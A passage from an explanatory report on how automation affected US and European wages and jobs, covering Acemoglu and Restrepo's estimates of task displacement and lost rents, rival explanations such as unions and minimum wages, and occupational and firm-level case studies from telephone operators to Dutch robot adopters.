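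Across the 500 groups, workers with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while those in the middle and lower middle of the pay range lost between 15% and 20% of theirs. Pay in a group with 10 percentage points more task displacement fell by about 24% relative to other groups, and differences in displacement account for 66% of the variation in wage changes. After controlling for education, sex, work in manufacturing and the growth or decline of whole industries, these figures fall to about 20% and 53%.

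These are losses relative to other groups. To estimate actual gains and losses, Acemoglu and Restrepo need the full model.

### Losing the better-paid jobs

Because employers in the model prefer to automate jobs that pay worker rents, the better-paid members of an exposed group should lose most.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect of task displacement separately at each point of a group's own pay range. Between the 5th and 40th percentiles, 10 percentage points more displacement went with a fall in pay of about 16%. The fall was 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, and it stayed larger than at the bottom until about the 95th. At the 99th percentile it was again roughly the same as at the bottom, which fits their model if some of a group's best jobs can't be automated.

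These are percentiles within a group. The 80th percentile of men without a high-school diploma might be a unionised machine operator whose wage is near the middle nationally. Automation in this period therefore reduced wage inequality within some groups while widening the gaps between groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this helps explain why pay gaps among Americans without a degree stopped growing in the 1990s and then narrowed, while gaps among graduates kept growing.

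With the full set of controls, 10 points more displacement lowered a group's average pay by 19%. A fall in the group's base wage, measured at the 30th percentile, accounted for 15.3 points of this. The other 3.7 points, about a fifth of the total, came from additional losses higher up the group's wage distribution, which the economists interpret as lost rents.

This interpretation needs support because the better-paid members of a group might have lost more for other reasons. Their skills could have gone out of demand, or their jobs could have paid more because the work was unpleasant. The economists therefore also measured rents directly and checked whether exposed groups had moved out of jobs that paid rents.

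| Evidence on rents | Extra pay in the jobs lost to automation |
|---|---|
| Additional pay loss above the group's 30th percentile | 37% |
| The same, after removing pay for working conditions | 28% |
| Pay gaps between industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% |
| Pay cuts of laid-off workers who found another job | 20% |
| How seldom workers moved to another employer | 28% |
| How seldom workers quit into unemployment | 45% |

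Laid-off workers' pay cuts are measured by comparing the same person's pay before and after the layoff, so they can't reflect differences in ability between people. Quit rates help show whether high pay only makes up for danger or night work, because workers hold on to jobs that pay them more than they could get elsewhere but have no special reason to keep jobs that only compensate them for bad conditions. Groups exposed to automation ended up in jobs that people leave more often. For every 10 points of displacement, the monthly rate of moving to another employer was 0.15 percentage points higher.

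The weakest part of this evidence is the adjustment for working conditions, which comes from a single 1977 survey averaged by industry, so it does not distinguish day shifts from night shifts within a plant. Estimates based on quit rates do not use that survey and give similar results. The estimates range widely, from about 20% to 45%, but all are in the same direction.

### The national estimates

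Acemoglu and Restrepo then estimated the effects on the whole economy, including ripple effects. They found that workers exposed to automation bore only about 40% of the fall in base wages from displacement, and that the rest spread to other groups.

Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in inequality between the groups from 1980 to 2016. Lost rents make up 10 of those 52 percentage points, and the other 42 come from lower demand for the exposed groups' work. The same two economists had earlier estimated that lower demand accounted for 50%, using a model in which nobody earned rents. They think that model counted some of the lost rents as displacement.

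Lost rents matter most for people without a degree. The real pay of men without a degree fell by 6.5%. The model's estimate of the fall due to automation is 2.4% without lost rents and 8% with them, and the larger figure implies that other changes raised these men's pay slightly. For women without a degree, including lost rents turns an estimated gain of 2.4% into a loss of 2.2%.

Automation raised the average real wage of American workers by only 0.5% over 36 years. Without the loss of rents, it would have raised the average wage by 4.5%.

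The productivity results follow from the same loss. Automation cut costs by enough to raise total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by 3%. Moving workers out of jobs where an additional hour produced more took away most of that gain. How much depends on the premium that the lost jobs had paid:

| Assumed premium in automated jobs | Share of the 3% gain lost | Net change in productivity, 1980–2016 |
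|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | +1.3% |
| 35% (central estimate) | 90% | +0.3% |
| 50% | more than all of it | −0.5% |

Measured US productivity rose by about 30% in those years, so by this estimate nearly all of the increase came from other technologies. By the same estimate, automation raised total output by 14.4%, much more than it raised productivity, but most of the additional output went into building machines. Household consumption rose by less than half a percent at the central estimate.

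The 3% is the least certain figure here. The economists had no separate data on savings from other kinds of automation, such as office software, so they applied the 30% cost saving from industrial robots to all of it. If payroll software saved employers far more than 30% of the cost of the clerks it replaced, the net gain was larger and the share lost to rents smaller. The finding that groups losing more tasks lost more pay does not depend on that assumption.

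### What "accounts for" means

An estimate that automation accounts for 52% of a change does not prove that the change would have been half as large without automation.

The 52% figure covers only inequality between groups. It excludes any widening of the pay gap between, for example, two American-born men of the same age, race and education. It also excludes profits, dividends and rents on property, because the data are on hourly wages. Dizikes applies the figure to the growth of "income inequality" as a whole and attributes a fifth of that growth to lost wage premiums. In the paper, lost premiums account for only a fifth of automation's effect, or about a tenth of the rise in inequality between groups.

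The evidence is also a correlation across groups. The groups that did routine work in fast-automating industries were mostly people without degrees, many of them in factories, and other changes after 1980 affected them too. When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for the other influences they had measured, the estimated effect of displacement fell by a fifth, so some of the simple correlation had other causes. The remaining estimate may still reflect influences that nobody measured.

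Far more Americans went to college in 2016 than in 1980, so people without a high-school diploma had become a smaller and probably more disadvantaged part of the population. Some of the fall in their pay may reflect this change in the group's makeup. The adjustment for education removes this effect only if it was similar for everyone with the same level of schooling.

The shares of a wage change that studies attribute to different causes don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a unionised plant pays $30 an hour, the union loses members, and the owner then buys machines and hires cleaners at $16. A study of unions will attribute the $14 drop to union decline, while a study of technology will attribute it to automation. Both can be right, because each change may have been necessary for the drop.

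### Minimum wages, unions and trade

The falling real value of the minimum wage is another explanation for the growth in wage inequality. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990, and inflation cut its value by almost a third. Autor, Manning and Smith (2016), in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality over Three Decades*, attributed roughly a third of the growth in the gap between low-paid and median workers during the 1980s to this decline. Their estimate is much lower than some earlier ones, but it is still a large effect on low-paid workers from a single policy.

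A falling minimum wage does not explain the pattern within groups, because it should hurt the lowest-paid most, and the biggest losses were among people earning well above the minimum. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether wage floors distorted their results by adjusting for how many of a group's members earned the minimum and, separately, by dropping every group that averaged less than $10 an hour in 1980. Losses were still larger in the upper part of each group's pay range. Wage floors mostly affect the lowest-paid workers, while automation mostly affects those somewhat above them.

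The decline of unions overlapped with automation. *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Western and Rosenfeld, 2011) attributes between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality from 1973 to 2007 to the decline in union membership. Over that period, private-sector membership fell from 34% to 8% among men and from 16% to 6% among women. The upper estimate includes the influence of unions on non-union employers, who once followed union pay to some extent.

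Acemoglu and Restrepo reply in their 2021 paper that their measure captures automation and, to a lesser degree, offshoring, and that union decline does not seem to play a major role. That reply is less decisive than it sounds, because union pay is one source of the rents that their later study finds employers automating away. Part of what that study counts as an effect of automation is therefore also the loss of union jobs. Wage records show that the better-paid jobs disappeared, but they are a poor guide to whether automation or weaker unions made that possible.

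Trade's effect is clearest in manufacturing. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Trade can also destroy rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Borjas and Ramey's estimate that trade raised the pay advantage of college graduates by 1.3 to 2.6% between 1976 and 1990, with 15 to 33% of that effect coming from lost rents. This share is close to the fifth of automation's effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to lost rents.

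Autor, Dorn and Hanson later compared the two influences across commuting zones. Zones exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs overall, especially among people without a degree, while zones with many routine jobs changed their mix of occupations without a net loss of employment. A manufacturing town could suffer both effects. Partly for this reason, Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust their estimates for a group's share of factory work in 1980. They call this adjustment conservative, because automation is one reason factories shed their better-paid jobs.

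### Did low-paid work really gain?

The evidence that middle-wage occupations shrank is stronger than the evidence that low-wage ones grew. In *Don't Blame the Robots*, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) pointed out that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking as a share of employment since the 1950s, including in decades when pay gaps were stable. This decline therefore can't by itself explain why inequality began to rise around 1980. They also found that most of the growth in wage inequality happened within occupations, and that the pattern of growth in both low- and high-paid occupations broke down after 2000. Low-paid occupations kept growing, but high-paid ones did not gain as they had before, and low-wage workers' pay did not move closer to the middle.

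Autor accepted much of the last point in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), where he noted that employment in low-paid manual occupations grew after 2000 without a matching rise in pay. He attributed this to the supply of workers, since people who lose middle-paid work can easily move into service jobs. By this explanation, automation did not guarantee the 11% rise in service pay up to 2005.

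Hunt and Nunn (2022) doubt that low-paid occupations grew when others say they did. They sorted American workers into pay brackets with fixed, inflation-adjusted limits and tracked the share of workers in each from 1973. The middle share fell, the top share grew strongly, and the bottom share declined slightly. When they looked at occupations instead, the share of employment in low-paid ones rose only between 2002 and 2012. They attributed the apparent growth before that to changes in how the Census Bureau classified jobs. If they are right, low-paid occupations started growing some 20 years after pay gaps began to widen, and the same wave of computers is unlikely to have caused both.

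However, fixed pay brackets measure something somewhat different from employment by occupation. When real wages rise, a cleaner can move out of the bottom bracket and still be a cleaner, so the bracket can shrink while the number of cleaning jobs grows. The objection about job classifications is harder to dismiss. Autor and Dorn had built a consistent list of occupations to deal with it, and the disagreement is over whether such a list can correct for the breaks in the official one.

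Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimates avoid the problem because they use occupation data only from 1980 and then follow groups of people. Their evidence on moves out of better-paid jobs compares occupations in 1980 and 2016, but using industries alone gives similar results. Neither result shows low-paid workers gaining, and in the full model automation lowered the pay of men and women without degrees, whichever jobs they ended up in.

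### Low pay after 2020

That study's data stop in 2016, so they miss a rise in low wages that few economists had expected. When American businesses reopened after the pandemic closures, restaurants, shops and warehouses struggled to find staff. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that pay at the bottom rose much faster than at the top. They estimate that this reversed about a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between the 90th and 10th wage percentiles. Young workers without a college education gained most, particularly those who changed employers.

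The three economists read this as a fall in monopsony power, because low-paying firms in those years lost workers to better-paying ones. Automation did not reverse between 2020 and 2023, so the episode is a useful check on the long-run estimates. Because workers could leave more easily, pay at the bottom rose more in three years than the growth of service jobs had raised it in most of the previous decades.

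The lowest-paid workers' advantage in wage growth shrank as hiring slowed. During 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker showed pay rising more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid quarter. This does not erase the earlier gain at once, because the pay gap widens each year only by the difference between the two growth rates. But slower hiring weakens the bargaining position that produced the gain, since a cook who can't easily find a better offer has less leverage with an employer.

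## Histories of single occupations: what work is left after automation

We learn little from grouped wage records about what happens inside a job when a machine takes over part of it. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Software now records transactions and reconciles bank statements for accounting clerks, and it tracks stock and works out prices for inventory clerks. Yet over about four decades, the two jobs moved in opposite directions.

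| United States | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks: number | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: hourly pay after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The employment counts and pay figures come from Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), and the percentages come from their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). The two sources agree, though the rounded counts give a 31% fall in the number of accounting clerks. Inventory clerks earned $1.23 an hour more than accounting clerks in 1980 and $5.74 less in 2018. Average pay across all occupations rose by roughly a quarter over those years, so accounting clerks gained relative to the average while inventory clerks fell far behind it.

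### The tasks that remain

Autor and Thompson explain the split by the tasks that remained in each job. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping but still solved problems in the accounts, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had required some knowledge, such as computing prices, and still did the counting, stocking and weighing.

In their model, people with more expertise can do every task that people with less can do, but not vice versa. To hold a job, a worker must also be able to do every task in it that machines have not taken over.

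Suppose an inventory clerk must both shelve and price stock, and anyone can shelve it but only 60% of workers know enough to price it. Once software does the pricing, the other 40% can apply too. More people take the job, and its pay falls to what an untrained worker can earn elsewhere. The newcomers gain because the job used to be closed to them, but the existing clerks are paid less. Workplace trials have begun to test whether an AI assistant that passes on expert advice can open up jobs in the same way.

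Suppose only 30% of workers can sort out accounts that don't balance, while most can type in the figures. If software takes over the typing, the same 30% are qualified for the work that remains. Each of them can handle more accounts and nobody new can compete with them, so their pay rises.

The model explains the pay of accounting clerks better than it explains how many there are. In the model, automating the easy tasks disqualifies nobody, so the number of people in the harder job holds steady, though it falls relative to employment in the jobs that have opened up. In reality, the number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third.

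The model also assumes that when a job becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to keep its workers busy. Without that assumption, higher productivity alone could explain the fall in clerks' employment, since a company needs only so much bookkeeping. Bessen similarly explains job losses in cloth and steel by saturated demand, and Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative explanation for the clerks.

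### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the idea on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise in each task based on vocabulary. People who often discuss something that outsiders rarely meet tend to settle on a short word for it, so a rare word that appears mainly in one subject is a sign of specialised knowledge. "Elasticity", for example, belongs mostly to economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it counts for less because writers use it on all sorts of subjects.

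The score of a word is

100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is the number of times the word appears in a million words of school and college reading, adjusted for how widely it spreads across subjects. "Luminance" scores about 70, and "color", which is roughly a thousand times more common, scores 39. A task's score is the average over the words in its official description, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Autor and Thompson then express the scores in standard deviations, a measure of how much occupations differ. Proofreaders are at the 25th percentile of all US employment by this score and electricians at the 75th, and the gap between them is 1.3 standard deviations.

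Word rarity is sometimes a crude guide to expertise. "Mop" is rare in print, although mopping takes little training, so the economists corrected the extremes with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know. They did not correct the scores of managers, which are low because official descriptions of their work use vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Still, the score predicts pay across 303 occupations. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and much of the link remained among occupations whose workers had similar education.

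The economists then compared the US government's task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. To match tasks despite changes in wording, they used software that converted each description into coordinates, placing similar meanings close together. Among file clerks, for example, operating a keypunch disappeared, entering data into computer systems appeared, and putting papers into cabinets stayed. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks listed in 1977 and about two thirds of those that had disappeared by 2018.

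Within the same broad type of work, changes in tasks went with these changes in pay and employment:

| Change in an occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | about 2% higher | about 5% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | about 3% higher | about 14% higher |

Accounting clerks follow the pattern in the first row, and inventory clerks follow its reverse. These effects are small compared with everything else that affects wages. Changes in expertise account for about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for the type of work and the number of tasks.

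Jobs change for many reasons besides software, so Autor and Thompson also ran a test based only on what each job involved in 1977. They calculated how the expertise each job required would have changed if all its routine tasks had disappeared. Relative pay later fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose by a similar amount in those predicted to gain it.

The result for employment is much weaker. Across 300 occupations, the calculation did not predict which jobs would grow or shrink until the economists dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators. They had already left out bank tellers, typists and mail carriers because every listed task in those jobs was routine, so no tasks would have remained to score. This test therefore leaves out two of the best-known cases of automation, although the simpler comparison across all 303 occupations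 includes both.

The pay figures also don't follow individuals, so the 39% rise leaves out the later pay of a bookkeeper who lost the job in 1990 and became a shop assistant. An occupation's average pay can rise because employers pay the same people more, or because they replace them with people who would have earned more anywhere. Autor and Thompson's analysis suggests that both happened, but it is too imprecise to separate their effects.

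### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 2% of working American women were telephone operators. Operators at the local exchange connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The job usually required a high-school education and paid well for young women's work. From the late 1910s AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced local operators with rotary dials and mechanical switches, one city at a time, and each changeover took a few minutes.

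Cities switched to dial at different times, which made a comparison possible. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated each city's switch from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then used the 1910 to 1940 censuses to compare 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. Because size was the main reason a city switched early, they allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups.

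The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still needed a person, and the telephone companies gave this more complex work to better-trained and more experienced operators. Young, white, American-born women made up 69% of telephone company operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940.

So far this fits Autor and Thompson's account of a job that loses its easy tasks. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so it is unknown whether the remaining operators earned more. Machines later took over most of the remaining work too. Autor and Thompson therefore treat the occupation as an exception, because their theory assumes that every job keeps some tasks that no machine can do.

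Feigenbaum and Gross also followed the women who already worked as operators. Most women changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to trace in old records, so the economists used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood. Because the sample includes only women whom somebody had added to a family tree, they gave more weight to the kinds of women it under-represents.

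Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job than those in cities that had not, a drop of about a third in the share who stayed. Those who had been over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women of any age who were still working tended to be in occupations that paid 5% to 6% less. That figure is based on what each occupation typically paid women in 1940, not on the operators' own wages, so it misses any pay cut within an occupation.

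Some of the losses to operators came too early to show up in a ten-year comparison. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later 51 of them had work, 18 back at the telephone company and 33 with shops, offices, factories and other employers. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. Their employment rate was about the same as in cities that still had manual exchanges, and other jobs replaced the missing ones:

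| Occupation | Change in share of young working women after the switch |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.5 percentage points |
| Restaurant workers | +0.8 |
| Typists and secretaries | +0.5 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.1 |

Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs, which paid about as much as operator jobs. Teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. The typical pay of the occupations young women entered fell by about 1% overall, and by about 2% for those under 21.

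Feigenbaum and Gross think young women's employment recovered because employers found new work for the women the exchanges no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper telephone service can't explain the recovery, because companies usually raised their rates when they installed dial. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, though, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial.

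The finding of no overall job loss is also less certain than it looks, because the margin of error on the employment rate is wide enough to include a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The wage comparison uses fewer cities and cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction. The study covers young white women born in the United States, since AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

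### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over the task that most people associated with bank tellers, yet for decades the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) summarises the figures, which Bessen assembled from scattered sources.

Bessen's main explanation is that banks opened more branches. A branch with cash machines needs fewer tellers, so it costs less to run. If every branch cuts its tellers by a third, a bank needs 50% more branches to employ the same number. Tellers' work also shifted from counting cash towards dealing with customers and selling them other bank services.

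The teller figures don't show what would have happened without cash machines. Banks also opened branches because US states were lifting their limits on them in the same decades, and a 1994 federal law let banks branch across state lines. If deregulation caused most of the expansion, cash machines may have cut teller jobs below what they would otherwise have been, even while the total grew. A national count of tellers has no comparison group, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities with and without dial telephones.

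The starting date also affects how much teller employment appears to have grown. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. If the number held steady or rose only slightly as ATMs spread, much of that doubling must have come before the machines were common.

Teller jobs have since declined sharply. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The 2025 count is 43% below the Ford School's figure for 2010, while the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a decline of nearly 30% since 2010. The two comparisons must start from different counts for 2010.

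In an earlier edition of its profile, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the decline to online and mobile banking. Cash machines let each branch run with fewer tellers, but customers still visited branches, and growth in the number of branches offset the effect of the machines. Depositing cheques by phone removed one reason to visit, so the number of branches began to fall.

The tellers' history supports Bessen's argument about demand more than Autor and Thompson's argument about expertise. In the expertise model, a job that becomes easier to enter gains workers and pays less, while one that becomes harder to enter pays more and employs relatively fewer people. Teller numbers rose while the job moved towards advice and selling, which is not obviously easier than counting cash. Even after this change, tellers' median pay in 2025 was $20.69 an hour, almost $4 below the median for all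 occupations. The Burning Glass Institute finds that only 4% of tellers move into better-paid roles such as loan officer.

### Self-checkouts and ordering kiosks

Shops and restaurants are going through a similar change. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the share of working women who were telephone operators in 1920 was similar to the share of US workers who are cashiers or customer service workers today. In *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that four sectors will lose jobs over the decade, with most of the losses in retail.

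Self-checkout automates a smaller share of the work than the dial telephone exchange did. The customer scans and bags the goods, and the software adds up the bill and takes the payment. Sales per employee can overstate the gain in productivity because customers do part of the cashier's work without pay.

Cashiers still work in self-checkout areas, where they help confused customers, deal with machine errors and watch for theft, often across several machines at once. Knowing which tasks remain is not enough to work out how many cashiers a shop would have employed without the machines, or what they would have earned.

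Some restaurants put tablets on their tables so that diners can order and pay without waiting for staff. If this shortens meals, waiting staff can serve more parties in an evening, which might bring in more tips or let the restaurant schedule fewer staff. A counter kiosk takes over the order-taker's job, but kitchen staff still cook the food. Restaurants may install kiosks in response to higher wages, which makes it harder to tell whether the machine or the wage changed the staffing.

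Autor and Thompson's expertise score gives some idea of what to expect for cashiers' pay. Cashiers average 1.3 standard deviations below the typical occupation, slightly lower than janitors, so the job had little expertise for a machine to remove. Pay could rise if the remaining work became harder to learn. Calming an angry customer or spotting a theft is more demanding than scanning items, but employers give both tasks to people with a few days' training. Unless employers start to require more training, cashiers who take on the harder work have little protection from competition for their jobs.

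## Payroll and tax records of workers whose employers automate

Average pay in an occupation leaves out the people who have left it. Economists follow those people through tax and payroll records, which list an ID number for both the worker and the employer in each job. Some researchers add company accounts or customs data to find out when a firm bought machines. They can then identify everyone who worked there before the purchase and see, years later, who is still there, who works elsewhere and who is out of work.

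It is hard to choose a comparison group for workers whose employers automate, because firms that automate usually pay more to begin with. In Dutch industry, workers at firms that bought robots earned an average of €32 an hour between 2009 and 2020, against €24 elsewhere, according to *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025). Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap like that, and economists check whether pay in the two groups moved in parallel in the years before automation. Many studies also use a worker fixed effect, which compares each worker's pay with their own usual pay, so that hiring a better-paid person doesn't look like a raise.

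### Growing firms and shrinking rivals

Studies of firms tend to find job growth at those that automate. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that automating firms in the Netherlands add staff and revenue faster than other firms. But their job growth slows markedly around the time they automate, so they seem to have been growing for other reasons.

An employer that automates also grows partly by taking business from its competitors. Suppose two furniture factories have 100 workers each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 104 workers, while the other loses orders and shrinks to 90. Comparing the two would suggest that robots raise employment by 14%, although together the factories have lost six jobs.

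Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that Dutch firms that adopted robots increased their output by 14.9% and their total hours worked by 4.3%, relative to similar firms without robots. At firms that did not adopt, hours fell by 6% and output by 4.4% for each standard-deviation increase (a typical difference between firms) in their competitors' use of robots. To avoid mistaking a general slump in an industry for an effect of robots, they predicted Dutch adoption from robot installations in the same industries in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier.

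Existing workers can also be worse off when their firm grows. At Dutch firms that adopted robots, total hours rose because of new hires, but the hours of existing workers fell by about 2%.

Output per hour rose by about 10% at the adopting firms, while average hourly pay rose by 2.5% and the labour share fell by 4.6 percentage points.

### Days out of work at Dutch firms

Most research on individual firms looks at factory robots. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) covers every private sector except finance, because it uses an entry in Dutch company accounts for payments to outside automation specialists. According to the 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues, these payments buy technology such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The draft covers 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016, with about 5 million workers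 a year.

Firms tend to buy automation in bursts. The economists count a burst when

(automation costs in one year ÷ average total costs) ≥ 3 × (the firm's average ratio in all other years)

A firm that normally spends 0.3% of its costs on automation would have to spend at least 0.9% in one year to count as having a burst. About 29% of the firms had at least one burst, and the economists treat each firm's largest as the moment it automated. They then compare workers at firms that have automated with similar workers at firms that will do so later.

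Workers who had been at an automating firm for at least three years became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost, on average, earnings worth 9% of one year's pay. The estimate in the 2020 draft was 10%.

Workers lost earnings because they spent days without work; daily pay did not fall for those who had jobs. Benefits replaced only part of the lost earnings, and older workers became more likely to retire early. Losses were larger for older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms.

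An average loss of 9% of a year's pay can include much larger individual losses. If one worker in ten bore all of it, that worker would lose 90% of a year's pay and the other nine would lose nothing. The true distribution is less extreme, but an average over everyone on the payroll is a poor measure of how much a laid-off worker loses.

Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. That fits the distinction between machines that take over tasks and tools that people use, although the accounts don't show how either purchase changed the work. They also don't list workers' occupations, so when a supermarket installed self-checkouts, the data show what happened to its staff as a whole, not to its cashiers.

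### Robots and the colleagues of the people they replace

Acemoglu and colleagues do know many workers' occupations, because they matched the tax records with labour force surveys. They call a worker "directly affected" if the person had a blue-collar job with highly routine tasks, as about one in ten Dutch industrial workers did. Their equation for a worker's pay is, in simplified form,

log hourly pay = β₁ × (robots × directly affected) + β₂ × (robots × everyone else) + worker, firm, industry and place effects

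The variable "Robots" is 0 until a firm has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, and 1 afterwards. Only 218 firms passed that threshold, but they employed nearly 7% of the workers in the data. β₁ is the change in pay for people whose work a robot can do, and β₂ is the change for their colleagues.

| Comparison | Directly affected workers | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similar workers, before and after robots | −5.4% | +3.4% |
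| The same workers, before and after robots | about −1% | +1.5% |

Both effects shrink by more than half when the economists follow the same people over time. Their main explanation is that firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do, and that those people's pay was growing faster anyway.

The 1% loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a gap between the groups is stronger. Robots lowered the pay of directly affected workers by 2.3% relative to colleagues in the same firm and year. Defining "directly affected" by job titles such as welder gave a relative loss of 2.6%, and defining it by low education gave 3.4%. Workers aged 55 or over and women did worse than others.

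Even at firms without robots, hourly pay for workers whose tasks robots could not do rose by 3% when competitors' use of robots rose by one standard deviation, probably because the firms adopting robots were competing to hire them. The personal incomes of workers whose tasks robots could do fell by about 4.6% relative to those colleagues.

The two Dutch studies measure different things, which may explain why Bessen and colleagues find lost days of work and no cut in pay rates, while Acemoglu and colleagues find diverging pay and little effect on whether existing workers have a job. Bessen and colleagues had no data on occupations, so they could not separate the pay of workers who lost from that of workers who gained, and the losses and gains may have cancelled out. Their measure of automation also covers far more than industrial robots. Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on pay from four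 years before a robot purchase to one year after it. One year is a short time to observe people losing their jobs, especially under strict dismissal rules.

### German plants that kept their workers but hired fewer young people

German social security records follow people for decades but don't show which plants bought robots. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, estimated each county's exposure between 1994 and 2014 instead, by adding up over all industries

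(industry's share of the county's jobs) × (robots added per worker in that industry nationally)

The car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers in that time. A county with a fifth of its jobs in car plants would therefore score at least 20, compared with an average of 4.6. To avoid picking up changes in German demand, the economists predicted these figures from robot purchases in seven other European countries.

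Dauth and colleagues estimate that each extra robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and roughly 2 more jobs in the rest of the local economy, so total employment hardly changed. Neither job estimate is clearly different from zero under the more cautious of their two methods for calculating margins of error.

People who worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant 20 years later if their county had more robots. About three quarters of this extra job security came from time spent in a different occupation at the same plant, usually one with better pay and less routine work. For example, a welder might become a technician.

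About half of the fall in manufacturing jobs came from lower hiring of young people who had not yet entered the labour market in 1994, a loss that would not be counted in a study of existing workers only. Many of these young people found work in services instead, where most of the growth was in firms that serve other businesses, from IT to cleaning and security. In exposed counties more young people had degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships, so some may have ended up better off than they would have been in a factory.

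Dauth and colleagues also tracked the earnings of individual manufacturing workers and found that, on average, robots barely changed them. Workers who stayed at their plants gained, while those who had to leave usually took a pay cut and did not easily recover. Some of that difference may reflect which workers the plants chose to keep.

### Finnish firms that bought machines to make something new

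A Finnish government programme subsidised manufacturers that invested in new technology. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) uses the sharp jumps in investment that the subsidies caused to study how advanced equipment affects a firm's workforce. Employment rose, and the mix of skills stayed the same.

The study's explanation is that these firms bought the equipment to make new products, not to make the old ones with fewer people. ETLA, the Finnish institute that published the study, adds that many of the country's manufacturers specialise in flexible, high-value production, where machines mainly improve quality and make delivery more reliable.

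The Finnish result is good evidence that new machines need not replace workers. It is weaker evidence about automation, because "advanced equipment" includes machines that take over no human task, and a firm seeking a subsidy to expand its product range has different plans from one trying to cut its wage bill. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about a French study that also found job gains, even for unskilled production workers, because its data on equipment spending mixed automated and ordinary machinery.

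### Shops near a new Amazon warehouse

Low-paid service workers can lose income when another company's technology draws customers away. *Creative Destruction?* (Chava, Oettl and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened to shop workers when a large online retailer opened a warehouse nearby. Faster delivery gives people a reason to order online instead of going to a shop. The paper doesn't name the company, but the retailer had a Prime service and more than 90 warehouses by the end of 2016, which suggests it is Amazon.

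The economists used payroll data that 57 retail companies supplied to a credit bureau. The data cover 2.6 million people, or 18% of American retail employees, from 2010 to 2016. Because Amazon chose prosperous, densely populated places for its warehouses, the economists compared counties that already had a warehouse with counties that got one later, rather than with the rest of the country. The comparison uses 39 openings.

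After an opening, the labour income of shop workers in the county fell by 2.4%. Hourly workers lost 2.5%, or about $825 a year, while salaried staff lost little. Within two years the loss for hourly workers had grown to 4.2%. Workers up to 100 miles away also lost income, but the effect disappeared beyond that distance.

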